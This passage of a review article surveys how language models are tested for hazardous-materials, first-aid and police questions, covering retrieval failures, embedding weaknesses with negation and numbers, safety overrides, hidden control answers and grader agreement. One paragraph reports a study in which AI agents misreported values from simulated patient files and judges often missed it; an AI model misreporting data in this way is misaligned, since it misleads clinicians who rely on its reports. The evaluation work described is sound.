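Running new models through the existing questions would be quick, but a model could be penalised for asking about a missing fact, such as the container in the chlorine scenario. ChEmREF can't answer the model's question, and the judge could mark the model down for leaving out the distance. A model that gave the Guidebook's general figure with complete confidence would score better.

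## Oak Ridge's test of answers drawn from hazardous-materials regulations

The models in ChEmREF answered without reference documents. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, instead supplied models with about 40 documents on transporting hazardous materials and asked 100 questions about them. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 (Melton, Sorokine and Peterson, 2025, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generative Models for Document Queries in Transportation Safety*). The best system, a small model that searched the documents before answering, averaged 4.03. The researchers still would not recommend any of the systems for full use, because all of them sometimes gave false or contradictory answers.

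### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

Before anyone asks a question, a developer prepares the documents for retrieval by converting them to plain text and splitting them into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The lists are stored in an index, along with the passages and their sources.

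When a user types a question, the embedding model turns that into a list as well, and a program compares it with the lists in the index. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the list for the question, b is the list for a passage, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The program picks the passages with the highest scores, perhaps ten, and gives them to the language model along with the question. It also instructs the model to answer from those passages and cite the source. The first-aid assistant HandsOnAid also uses retrieval.

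Converting and splitting a document can damage its text. In the Guidebook's ammonia table, the distances can't be interpreted without the headings for container, wind and time of day. If the split falls between the headings and a row, the model gets a line of unlabeled numbers. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for searching research papers that avoids this by keeping tables whole and adding the section title to each passage.

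The index can also contain the wrong edition. South Korea split its national fire code into two new codes in 2022, and commercial search engines often still rank the old pages first. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) therefore built the fire-safety test in *Beyond Case Law* from the rules in force on 30 April 2025. They also had to transcribe about 2% of the provisions, because the official website stored their tables and formulas as images.

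Even with a clean index, the search often misses relevant provisions. Chae and colleagues took 876 questions that the public had sent to Korea's National Fire Agency and used the agency's replies to identify the relevant provisions. An ordinary keyword search found only 23% of these provisions in its first ten results, and two embedding models found 49% and 54%. One reason is that rules refer to other rules. For example, whether a floor counts as "windowless" depends on a fire-safety decree, which relies on a definition of floor area in a building decree that looks unrelated to the question. Making the search follow such references improved the results by only 5 points for one embedding model and 1 for the other. The Guidebook's guides and distance tables are linked in much the same way.

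The model may then answer from incomplete passages. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions. With both provisions, GPT-4o got 85% right. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the correct choice became "cannot be determined", and GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time. Four other models did so 43% to 54% of the time. Further training on legal text made two of those models more accurate when they had both provisions, but less likely to choose "cannot be determined" when they did not. A fire department that has a model trained on its manuals should therefore test it on questions for which some of the necessary pages have been withheld.

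### One hundred questions for a route planner

The Oak Ridge documents are mostly US federal regulations and guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and total just over a million words. Much of the text is about radioactive material. An expert in transport safety helped write the questions, which are the kind a planner might ask about routes, permits and labels. A planner has time to check an answer against the regulation. None of the published questions is about what to do at a leak. The study therefore provides evidence about planning, but little about how well retrieval would work at the scene.

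Melton and colleagues built their own retrieval system from free software, using a BGE embedding model and either Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3. It ran on ordinary hardware without a cloud service, which would suit an organisation with confidential plans. They also gave the documents to a customised ChatGPT and to Google's Vertex AI. Llama 2 with retrieval averaged 4.03, Vertex AI 3.41 and ChatGPT-4 3.03. Melton and colleagues report no average for Llama 3. All these models are old, and current ones would very probably do better.

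With 100 questions, the gap between first and second place is unlikely to be due to chance. But it does not show how much retrieval helps, because every system had the documents in some form and the systems used different underlying models. Measuring the benefit of retrieval would have required asking Llama 2 the same questions without the documents.

On the rating scale, 5 meant accurate, direct and detailed, and 4 meant accurate but padded or a little thin. A general answer got 3 if it often missed the point but had some value, and 2 if it had no useful information. An answer got 1 if it contained nothing relevant or if the model made something up, so declining to answer would score the same as inventing a regulation.

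Like ChEmREF's average for advice, the 4.03 average does not show how many answers were false. It could come from 97 fours and 3 fives, or from about 76 fives and 24 ones. In the second case, nearly a quarter of the answers would be useless or invented.

The three authors rated the answers themselves, without being told which system had written each one. They may often have guessed, because the published answers from their own system refer to "the provided documents". They do not report how often their ratings agreed. An outside expert helped with the questions but not with the ratings.

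### The answer about Title 49

One question was whether Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the US Department of Transportation's rules, has special rules for road shipments of radioactive material. The Oak Ridge system wrongly answered that "there are no specific regulations under Title 49" for such shipments. Part 397 of Title 49 has a subpart on routing them.

The answer also contradicts itself two sentences later, when it cites Titles 49 and 10 for the regulations on transporting radioactive material. It attributes Title 49 to the Department of Energy, whose rules are mainly in Title 10, and ends by advising the user to consult the relevant authorities. A careful reader would notice the contradiction, but a planner who stopped after the first sentence could route a radioactive load without looking up the rules. ChatGPT and Vertex AI, which had lower average scores,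 answered this question more accurately.

Melton and colleagues do not show which passages the system retrieved, so the cause is uncertain. The search may have missed the road rules, or the model may have received them and misinterpreted them. Developers need to know which happened, because a better search would fix only the first problem. Tests of such systems should save the retrieved passages with each answer.

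Retrieval is especially weak at supporting a claim that no rule exists, because proving the claim requires reading the whole collection and the model sees only a few passages. Cal Fire's chatbot had the same problem with evacuation orders. The system could safely have answered that the passages it found contained no such rule, and shown the planner where it had searched. An examiner can test for this by asking about rules that do exist and counting the false denials.

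### Saving expert time by comparing answers

Experts in transport safety are scarce, and the answers need rechecking whenever the model or the documents change. Melton and colleagues propose using the embedding model to reduce this work. A program calculates the cosine similarity between each new answer and one that experts have already rated, and the experts reread only the answers that differ in meaning. For most pairs of models, fewer than 10% of the answers were very different, so an expert might reread ten answers instead of a hundred. For ChatGPT and Vertex AI, about a quarter were very different.

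Having experts check only one of several similar answers saves work, but it can miss important differences. In the researchers' own example, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were asked which regulations apply to transporting hazardous materials, and their answers had a similarity of 0.975. Both listed rules for radioactive material, but only Llama 3 warned that these might not apply to other materials. Llama 2 also listed a training course as a regulation, while Llama 3 correctly called it guidance. An expert who had approved Llama 3's answer would not have seen Llama 2's.

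Embedding models are particularly poor at detecting the word "not". *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a paraphrase and with the headline's negation. Three BGE models scored the negation as more similar to the headline (0.94 to 0.96) than the paraphrase was (0.88 to 0.89). In a larger test of several embedding models, using sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored closer than the negation in only 77% of cases.

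Longer answers make the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of the text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants and its negation had a similarity of 0.98. In a medical example from *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three embedding models gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarities between 0.80 and 0.96. An answer telling a fire crew to "use water" would probably score much the same as one saying "do not use water".

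Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question of who owned over 15% of a company, for example, the answers gave 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On four-digit whole numbers they did no better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that newer models still tend to compare numbers by their digits rather than their size. Such models could confuse two of the Guidebook's ammonia distances, 30 and 300 metres, because the digits are almost the same.

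The method also assumes that the earlier rating was right. Melton and colleagues give two replies about when to use a Radioactive Yellow III label as an example of dissimilar answers, with a similarity of 0.494. One requires a transport index above 10 (the index is based on the radiation level one metre from the package), and the other requires 5,000 terabecquerels of radioactivity. Both are wrong, because an index above 1 is enough under the federal labelling rule, 49 CFR 172.403. An expert would have checked them because of the low score, but if two systems had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched.

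A safer version would combine the similarity score with a simple check that compares the numbers, units and words such as "not", "never" and "unless" in the two answers. The expert would reread any answer where any of these differ, plus a random sample of the rest. This would have caught the 0.975 pair, because only Llama 3's answer contains "may not be applicable". It would also flag many harmless differences, so the saving would be less than 90%.

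### Newer tests in emergency medicine and fire science

Later studies have compared the same model with and without retrieval. In *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (2025), Ge, Murtaza and colleagues created EMSQA, a set of about 24,300 practice questions for US ambulance-crew exams. Their system could search roughly 40,000 sections of textbooks, guidelines and other teaching material, plus four million patient records. In *FireSeek-Sci* (August 2026), Ding, Zheng and colleagues trained two small models on a fire engineering handbook and added retrieval from other references. A larger language model scored the models' answers from 0 to 10.

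| Model | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Ge and colleagues) | Exam questions correct | 72.4% | 78.1% |
| The same, with search guided by subject | Exam questions correct | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| FireSeek-Sci, 1.5 billion parameters (Ding and colleagues) | Score out of 10 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| FireSeek-Sci, 3 billion parameters | Score out of 10 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, not trained on fire science | Score out of 10 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

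In the second row, a program first predicts the subject of the question, such as trauma or airway care, and keeps only passages on that subject. The model also receives the predicted subject and the certification level. A professional would approach the question in a similar way. The method seems worth copying for hazardous materials, where the UN number could narrow the search even more reliably.

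How much retrieval helps depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model from 2025, got 92.4% of the EMSQA questions right without any documents. A larger version of Qwen3 passed simulated certification exams at all four levels with or without retrieval. At paramedic level it scored slightly lower with retrieval, although the difference could be due to chance. Exams mostly cover stable, widely published knowledge, which a strong model may already have learned. Retrieval matters more for information the model cannot have learned, such as a distance that changed after its training or a county's unpublished procedure.

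The EMSQA gains may also be larger than a crew would see in practice, where questions seldom come from the publisher of the reference material. About 5,700 of the test questions came from two private publishers, and the system could search study guides and slides from the same two.

Ge and colleagues examined 50 of the 661 questions that their best small system answered incorrectly. Their percentages fit 59 causes, so some answers evidently had more than one. Faulty reasoning from relevant passages accounted for 42% of the causes. In another 20%, the model had a relevant passage but relied on an irrelevant one, and in a further 20%, the search had found nothing relevant. Even a perfect search would therefore have left most of these errors in place. Most of the other errors came from misreading the question. For example, one question asked for the minimum age of a patient for a defibrillator,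 and the model gave a minimum age for the person using it.

FireSeek-Sci had similar trouble. The small model gave a wrong equation without retrieval when asked for the Grashof number, which engineers use to describe how hot gas rises. With retrieval, it gave the right equation but explained one symbol incorrectly. Retrieval also increased response time from one or two seconds to more than ten. The 24 people who tried the chatbot, mostly fire engineering students, rated its accuracy at 3.3 out of 5. Ding and colleagues recommend that experts verify any answer used for critical engineering decisions.

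### Showing approved text or writing new text

Many of these errors happen after the search, when the model writes the answer. A developer can prevent them by using the model only to find the right page and then displaying the approved text unchanged, so the model cannot change a distance or drop a "not". This also greatly reduces the experts' work, because they can review the Guidebook's orange guides once instead of checking every new answer a model writes. Testing is simpler too, because a program can check whether the system displayed the right page.

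A department can also display its own procedures. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that a model's answer may look reasonable but conflict with local protocols, and that small departures from them can have serious consequences in emergencies.

Exact quotation does not prevent omissions, however. Recski and colleagues' system returns only word-for-word extracts. In a test on 100 passages from research papers, their best extractor found only 45% of the relevant words, and about 65% of the words it selected were relevant. Another model found 73% of the relevant words, but only about a third of what it selected was relevant. Research papers are harder to search than a manual, so these figures may not carry over to the Guidebook. But an extract from Guide 125 could leave out the ban on water at the leak just as easily as a summary could. It is safer to display the whole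 guide, or a whole table row with its headings, and highlight the lines that seem most relevant.

The main objection is that real incidents combine hazards no single page covers. Suppose a crash leaves an ammonia tanker leaking beside a lorry carrying drums of sodium peroxide. Guide 125 recommends water spray to control the ammonia vapour, while Guide 144 forbids water on the peroxide. Displaying both pages would show the conflict but not resolve it. A model could suggest a way to control the vapour while keeping the drums dry. The suggestion might be good, but the crew would have no approved passage to check it against.

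Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Smart Fire Forecast with LLM-Powered Emergency Response*, argue that models relying on fixed sources such as regulations give generic advice about building fires because they lack information about the fire itself. Their system estimates temperatures across a building, even after a sensor fails, and a language model uses the estimates to answer questions from occupants, firefighters and commanders. They are right that a crew can't learn from a regulation which corridor is hottest. But a separate, specialised model produces the temperature estimates, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues rate the accuracy of such models as high and that of language models as only moderate, because of possible errors in logic. A system could therefore display the temperatures on a map, as CAMEO Chemicals does with the Guidebook's zones, without having a language model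 write the precautions.

The Guidebook also has an instruction for the crash with two chemicals, which is to telephone for advice at once. A model that finds both guides can display them, show that their instructions about water conflict, and put the emergency number at the top of the screen. If nobody answers in time, the incident commander may still want a suggestion from the model. That suggestion should appear separately from the approved text, labeled as not reviewed by an expert.

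## HandsOnAid: a first-aid assistant tested for dangerous instructions

An answer that a model writes itself can be mostly right and still contain an instruction that could kill someone. In November 2026, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (*HandsOnAid*) tested a small first-aid model for such instructions. HandsOnAid runs on a phone without a network and is meant for laypeople, not hazmat crews. Its best version averaged 2.51 out of 5, and Salvi and colleagues consider it unready for emergencies. Their checking methods are still useful for hazmat. They listed dangerous instructions, any of which fails an answer outright, and hid test answers among the real ones to see whether the judges noticed the dangers.

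### Forty-one questions

Salvi and colleagues started with Gemma 2B, a small open model from 2024, and compressed it to fit on a phone. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on first-aid questions and answers from *FirstAidQA*. ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote these questions and answers from a 2019 first-aid book, and people checked them.

Salvi and colleagues wrote 41 new test questions and reference answers with help from Claude Fable 5. The reference answers follow the guidelines of ANZCOR, the Australian and New Zealand resuscitation committee. A medical professional reviewed them twice and found 12 minor issues the first time. Even after revisions, the reviewer gave the set only 4.0 out of 5 for both safety and accuracy. Salvi and colleagues do not explain why it lost points, so the reference answers may still have faults.

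Answers could score from 0 to 5. A 5 was complete enough for a layperson to follow alone, a 3 missed one or two important steps, and a 1 contained dangerous or misleading advice. An answer that only told the user to call emergency services could score no more than 2, because HandsOnAid is for places that help may not reach. A hazmat test should change that limit, since calling for specialist help is one of a crew's first tasks.

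### How a safety override changes a score

A safety override is a scoring rule that fails an answer containing a listed dangerous instruction, however good the rest is. The HandsOnAid test lists twelve such instructions, including removing an object embedded in a wound, giving food or water to an unconscious person, and removing a tourniquet in the field. An answer containing any of the twelve must score 0 or 1.

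In one question, the user has pressed firmly on a forearm wound for ten minutes and the bleeding has not slowed. The reference answer is to apply a tourniquet 5 to 7 centimetres above the wound, tighten it until the bleeding stops, write the time on the skin and leave it on. If a model gave all the other steps correctly but added that the user should take the tourniquet off after half an hour, a judge who weighed one mistake against many correct steps might give the response a 4, but the override limits its score to at most 1.

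That takes three points off the answer but lowers the average over 41 questions by only 0.07, so a model could give several dangerous answers and still have a respectable average. Salvi and colleagues therefore counted the answers that broke an override as well. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter rule to a maternal-health assistant, failing any answer in which even one clinician flagged a critical error, whatever its average score. Of 150 answers, 147 passed, two scored too low and one had a critical error. ChEmREF had no such rule, so GPT-4o's advice against using water on burning sodium superoxide could still get half marks.

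An override can also be wrong, or right only in some countries. One of the twelve overrides fails any answer that recommends abdominal thrusts for choking. In the United States, the American Heart Association's *Part 7* recommends cycles of five back blows and five abdominal thrusts for adults with severe choking, so an answer that follows it would score 0 or 1. The Queensland Ambulance Service's *Foreign body airway obstruction* (2020) calls the area controversial and reports that the Australian council advises against the thrusts because of considerable evidence of harm. HandsOnAid's training answers mention abdominal thrusts or the Heimlich manoeuvre 41 times, but mention chest thrusts, the Australian alternative, only once.

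The tourniquet rule also has a practical problem. Rodgers, Bejmert and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the effectiveness of arterial pressure point techniques* that tourniquets need special training and equipment, which may not be available. Someone without a tourniquet needs advice on what else to try, and an override that assumes they have one could mark that advice as a failure.

### Hidden controls

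Four language models from different companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) judged the answers without being told which version of HandsOnAid produced them. Salvi and colleagues left out Google's Gemini because Google also makes Gemma. Each judge read every answer twice, once to score its quality and once to answer yes or no for each override and quote any unsafe phrase.

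Among the real answers were 45 controls, which the judges could not tell apart by any label.

| Control answer | Number | Required score |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | 13 | 4–5 |
| Only "call emergency services" | 13 | 0–2 |
| Fluent but unhelpful | 13 | 0–3 |
| One planted dangerous instruction | 6 | 0–1 |

All four judges scored every control in the required range and caught all six planted dangers. This is good evidence that they followed the scale and that fluent writing did not mislead them. They were less consistent on real answers. Each pair of judges gave the same score 53% to 64% of the time, but their scores were within one point at least 92% of the time.

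The six planted dangers covered only five of the twelve override types, so the judges' ability to detect the other seven is unknown. With only six examples, a judge that misses three in ten such instructions would still catch them all about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than a tenth of the dangers of one type, an examiner would need it to catch all of 29 varied examples. Covering all twelve types would take about 350 examples, which is feasible since each judge already made 664 calls. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also recommends using known errors of different severity, because a judge may treat a minor mistake and a fatal one alike.

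Salvi and colleagues do not report how often the safety check raised a false alarm by flagging a control with no planted danger. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) measured false alarms by planting 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files and comparing each altered record with its correct original. Six model judges flagged 56% of the correct records when given only the agent's final answer, but 6% when given the whole record and told to check each step. A majority of the judges still caught only 35% of the errors in which an agent misreported a value from the file. In nine of 40 reviewed cases that judges had passed as safe, the contradiction was mentioned in the judge's own explanation. Adding a program that applied fixed rules raised detection across all error types from 87% to 97%.

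Model judges also have trouble spotting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), they compared AI-written medical notes with the conversations behind them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a correct note from one with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts and then checked each one. Several of the HandsOnAid overrides concern missing steps, such as skipping rescue breaths for a drowning victim, and asking about each step by name resembles the method that helped in that study. But Salvi and colleagues describe their planted errors as dangerous instructions, so the controls probably did little or nothing to test omissions.

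### Better scores, but dangerous answers remain

Salvi and colleagues compared seven versions of the model.

| Version | Average score | Answers flagged by at least one judge (of 41) | Flagged by all four | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.26 | 16 | 6 | 134 |
| Base model with retrieval | 1.39 | 19 | 6 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.34 | 9 | 4 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned, less compressed | 2.32 | 11 | 4 | 43 |
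| Fine-tuned, with a retry for short answers | 2.36 | 8 | 5 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned, checking its own answers | 2.32 | 9 | 2 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 2.51 | 8 | 4 | 43 |

Fine-tuning improved the score on 34 of the 41 questions and lowered it on five. It also cut the number of flagged answers from 16 to 9. Some of that reduction may come from the answers being shorter, because an answer of 43 words has less room for a dangerous instruction than one of 134.

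At least one judge flagged 8 of the best version's 41 answers, or about one in five. With so few questions, the rate for similar questions could plausibly be from 10% to 34%. The count drops from eight to four if more judges must agree. When a test decides whether people may use a system, it makes sense to count a flag from any judge and have an expert settle the disputed cases. No judge gave any of the best version's answers a 5.

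Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model raised the average score by 0.17, which could be chance. The share of scores of 0 or 1 fell from 25.0% to 13.4%, a larger change than the average suggests, but Salvi and colleagues report no significance test for it. Retrieval searched only the model's own training examples, so it could not supply anything the training data lacked. It raised scores on four questions by more than a point and lowered them on four others. Salvi and colleagues turned retrieval off for seven topics where the examples had gaps or might mislead, including what to do when pressure fails to stop bleeding, so the model got no extra help on some of the questions where it most needed it.

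In *Pocket RAG*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave an even smaller model passages from World Health Organization manuals. Its score on first-aid questions rose from 80.5% to as much as 94.5%. The test was easier because the model only had to choose among four answers and the questions came from the same material. Still, the gain suggests that HandsOnAid should search an approved guideline.

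### Why the model's check of its own answers barely helped

In one version, HandsOnAid compared each answer with a list of dangers and labelled it safe or unsafe. Users saw a fixed message in place of any answer labelled unsafe. The average score hardly changed, and nine answers were still flagged by at least one judge, although the number flagged by all four judges fell from four to two.

The list of dangers left out two errors that all four judges had flagged in the fine-tuned model's answers: continuing to press on a wound when pressure has failed, and starting CPR on a conscious adult who is choking. A model following the list therefore had no instruction to reject either error.

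Even when the check correctly rejects an answer, the fixed message that replaces it helps little. The message covers only keeping the patient still, monitoring whether they breathe and respond, and withholding food, drink and medicines. It can score at most 2, and it doesn't explain how to stop heavy bleeding from an arm. A false alarm is worse because it replaces a useful answer with the same message. Salvi and colleagues do not report how many answers the check replaced, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

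The model may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise its mistakes. Only five of its 4,441 training answers mention a tourniquet. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated missing knowledge from a failure to use it. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 models were 64.5% less successful at correcting the error in their own answer, even though they had the knowledge to do so. For errors the models had actually made, however, presenting the error as the user's helped them catch only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to correct many of the rest.

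*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after being trained to do so. Salvi and colleagues trained HandsOnAid only to answer questions, and a newer model would probably check itself better. Still, a separate program with approved rules does not depend on what the model has learned.

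A rejected answer also needs a better replacement. The Canadian Red Cross's *First Aid App* already stores first-aid instructions on the phone for offline use. A system like HandsOnAid could show the relevant page from such an app, so a user with a bleeding patient would get instructions about bleeding.

### One professional's blind review

The medical professional who had reviewed the references later scored 40 answers, ten from each of four versions, without knowing which version each came from.

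| Version | Professional's average | Judges' average | Answers the professional flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.30 | 1.03 | 3 |
| Base model with retrieval | 1.60 | 1.30 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.30 | 2.15 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 2.40 | 2.23 | 1 |

The professional ranked the versions in the same order as the judges and gave slightly higher scores. This supports the finding that fine-tuning helped. It is weak evidence about retrieval, because an average advantage of 0.10 over ten questions amounts to a single point on one answer.

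As in ChEmREF, only one professional reviewed the answers. That reviewer had also helped correct the references and had them at hand while scoring, so an error missed during correction could have been missed again during scoring. The matching averages may also hide disagreement about individual answers, as they did for GPT-4o in ChEmREF. Salvi and colleagues do not report how often the professional and the judges agreed that a particular answer was dangerous.

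More reviewers would help only if a study reports more than their average rating. Okenla and colleagues used three columns of clinicians' ratings, which averaged 3.80 out of 4, but their measure of agreement between the clinicians gave values near zero.

### Fifteen seconds without a network

On a Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode, the fine-tuned model showed its first text after an average of 6.86 seconds and finished after 14.88 seconds. The answers averaged 48 words, which take perhaps another 10 to 15 seconds to read. The response times come from ten questions put to the version without retrieval, so they do not apply to the best-scoring version. With four processor threads instead of six, a full answer took 17.47 seconds.

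Other phone systems have similar speeds. Okenla and colleagues' assistant, which uses a newer small model, Gemma 4 E2B, took a median of 8.6 seconds to show its first text and 14.3 seconds to give a full answer. Pocket RAG showed its first text in 3.7 seconds, even with retrieval.

An assistant that works offline could help at a chemical release in a rural area with poor coverage, but the printed Guidebook needs neither a network nor a battery. An answer in fifteen seconds is fast enough for most hazmat decisions if it is right. A fair comparison would time crews with the model and with the book, from the first question to a correct action, including typing and checking.

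Speed also conflicts with safety checks. A user who sees text after seven seconds may act on the first sentence before the model has finished. To block a dangerous instruction, the phone has to hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, so the user would wait at least 15 seconds, plus the time for the check, before seeing anything.

### Safety overrides for hazmat

None of HandsOnAid's twelve overrides concerns a chemical release. The examples below come from the Guidebook and the incidents described earlier, and hazmat experts would have to approve and extend them before anyone used them.

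| Dangerous instruction | When it should fail an answer |
|---|---|
| Put water or foam on the fire | Materials under Guide 144, such as sodium peroxide |
| Keep water off the fire | Materials under Guide 143, such as potassium superoxide |
| Use dry chemicals on the fire | Materials under Guide 141, such as mercuric nitrate |
| Aim water at the leak | Ammonia and other gases under Guide 125 |
| Wash the pesticide away with water | Aluminium phosphide |
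| Enter the gas cloud without SCBA | Chlorine, ammonia and other gases toxic by inhalation |
| Let the public stay inside the initial isolation distance | Any release with a distance in the Guidebook's tables |

Most first-aid overrides apply to nearly every patient with a given injury. In hazmat incidents, whether water is dangerous depends on the substance, so a single list for all chemicals would reject some correct answers and accept some deadly ones. Experts could instead write one set of overrides for each of the Guidebook's orange guides and add entries for unusual substances. A program could then use the UN number to select the right entries.

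They should finish these lists before they see any model's answers, so they aren't tempted to fit the rules to a system they like. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends this for medical cases. It also recommends separating mandatory safety requirements from useful extras and naming acceptable alternatives in advance. For a chlorine leak, an answer might pass if it recommends either evacuation or sheltering indoors, since experts differ on which is better, but fail if it sends police into the cloud.

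The list should include omissions, such as failing to give a distance or mention breathing protection. It could also cover excessive caution, such as advising an unnecessary evacuation in a hazmat incident. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) similarly fails medical answers for unwarranted alarm as well as for false reassurance.

A program can check distances by comparing numbers, but checking the other overrides requires a judge that understands the sentence, because a good answer may mention a dangerous action to warn against it. The controls should therefore include correct warnings as well as planted dangers. The imagined crash with an ammonia tanker and drums of sodium peroxide would make a hard control, because an answer that recommends water spray should pass only if it also says to keep the water off the drums.

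A developer might also want to use the overrides to screen live answers, but that requires a much lower rate of false alarms than testing does. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of the records contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Crews who saw three false warnings for every real one would soon start to ignore the warnings.

No list will cover every danger. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and found that both versions often scored the same under detailed criteria. The criteria worked best when they named the specific fact to check. Adding known types of error to the criteria improved detection, but someone had to think of the error first. Hazmat experts should therefore also read a random sample of the answers that passed every override and add any new dangers they find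 to the list before the next test.

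## Police scenarios: comparing expert graders with model graders

Experts can't read every answer, so developers often have a model judge do most of the grading and ask experts to check the judge. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, did this with questions about police work. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with the experts', at 0.315 to 0.560 on the five criteria the researchers kept. The researchers concluded that model judges cannot fully replace human judgment when the stakes are high. None of their published examples involves a chemical release, but police officers are often the first to reach one, and the method would suit hazmat well.

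### Seventy-five questions from police manuals

Lee and colleagues call their method Police Action Scenarios. A scenario combines a situation, such as the officer's role and the type of incident, with an action, such as a legal judgment or a report. They tested one scenario, a planning task in which an officer about to start a shift mentally rehearses likely incidents.

The reference answers came from 1,602 Korean National Police Agency manuals. With guidance from police experts, Lee and colleagues divided the manuals into 8,348 usable entries and drew 75 question-answer pairs from them, each from a single entry. Fifty-one of the questions are about investigations and 13 are about the initial response to an incident.

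GPT-4, Gemini and Claude answered the questions from memory, giving 225 answers. Graders scored these and the 75 reference answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and on 15 criteria, such as factuality, completeness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues combined three automated evaluations with two expert reviews. They gave the model judge the reference answer alongside each answer and required it to explain its reasoning before giving a score. They describe the expert reviewers only as field police experts, without giving their rank or specialty, and do not report how often the two reviews agreed.

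Six of the 15 criteria predicted the overall score. Lee and colleagues kept the five of these on which the judge's scores also correlated significantly with the experts' scores.

| Criterion | Correlation between judge and experts |
|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.560 |
| Completeness | 0.409 |
| Factuality | 0.330 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.330 |
| Logical robustness | 0.315 |
| Logical explanation (dropped) | 0.203 |

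The published significance levels fit a comparison of about 90 answers. With all 300, even the 0.203 would have been clearly significant. The experts therefore probably graded fewer than a third of the answers, and the true value behind the 0.315 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

Harmlessness is not among the five selected criteria. The selection method favours criteria that correlate with overall quality, and a danger that appears in one answer out of hundreds hardly affects that correlation. A hazmat team that copied this step could drop the criterion it needs most, so it should keep its safety criteria regardless of the statistical results.

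### How the models scored

| Criterion | Reference answers | Gemini | Claude | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.88 | 3.06 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| Factuality | 4.15 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| Handling of numbers | 3.69 | 2.51 | 2.30 | 2.12 |
| Harmlessness | 4.11 | 4.10 | 3.82 | 3.80 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.84 | 3.57 | 3.59 |

The models' answers were almost as readable as the manuals but much less factual, and especially weak on numbers. In one published example, the answers contained no factual errors but left out the manual's procedures and any warning about unlawful arrest.

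The comparison favours the manuals, because Lee and colleagues chose each question to fit a manual entry and gave the models no documents. The models are also several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The reference answers' own score is a little odd, because if the judge graded them with the same prompt, it compared each one with an identical text and still took off more than a point on average.

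### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers that two graders mark the same way. Suppose an expert and a model each check 100 answers for dangerous advice.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flags | 2 | 2 |
| Expert passes | 2 | 94 |

They agree on 96 answers. But each grader flags only 4%, so, as with Phi-4's marks in ChEmREF, chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as

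κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₑ is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, so κ is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A program that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with this expert 96% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

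In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), experts gave 86% of 1,600 summaries the top mark for fluency. A judge that always gave the top mark would therefore have matched them 86% of the time, while one of the LLM judges tested matched them on only 13% of the summaries.

The police study measured correlation, which shows whether two graders put answers in a similar order. If an expert scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the model grader scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give an answer the same score. With a pass mark of 3, the model would pass the second answer and the expert would fail it.

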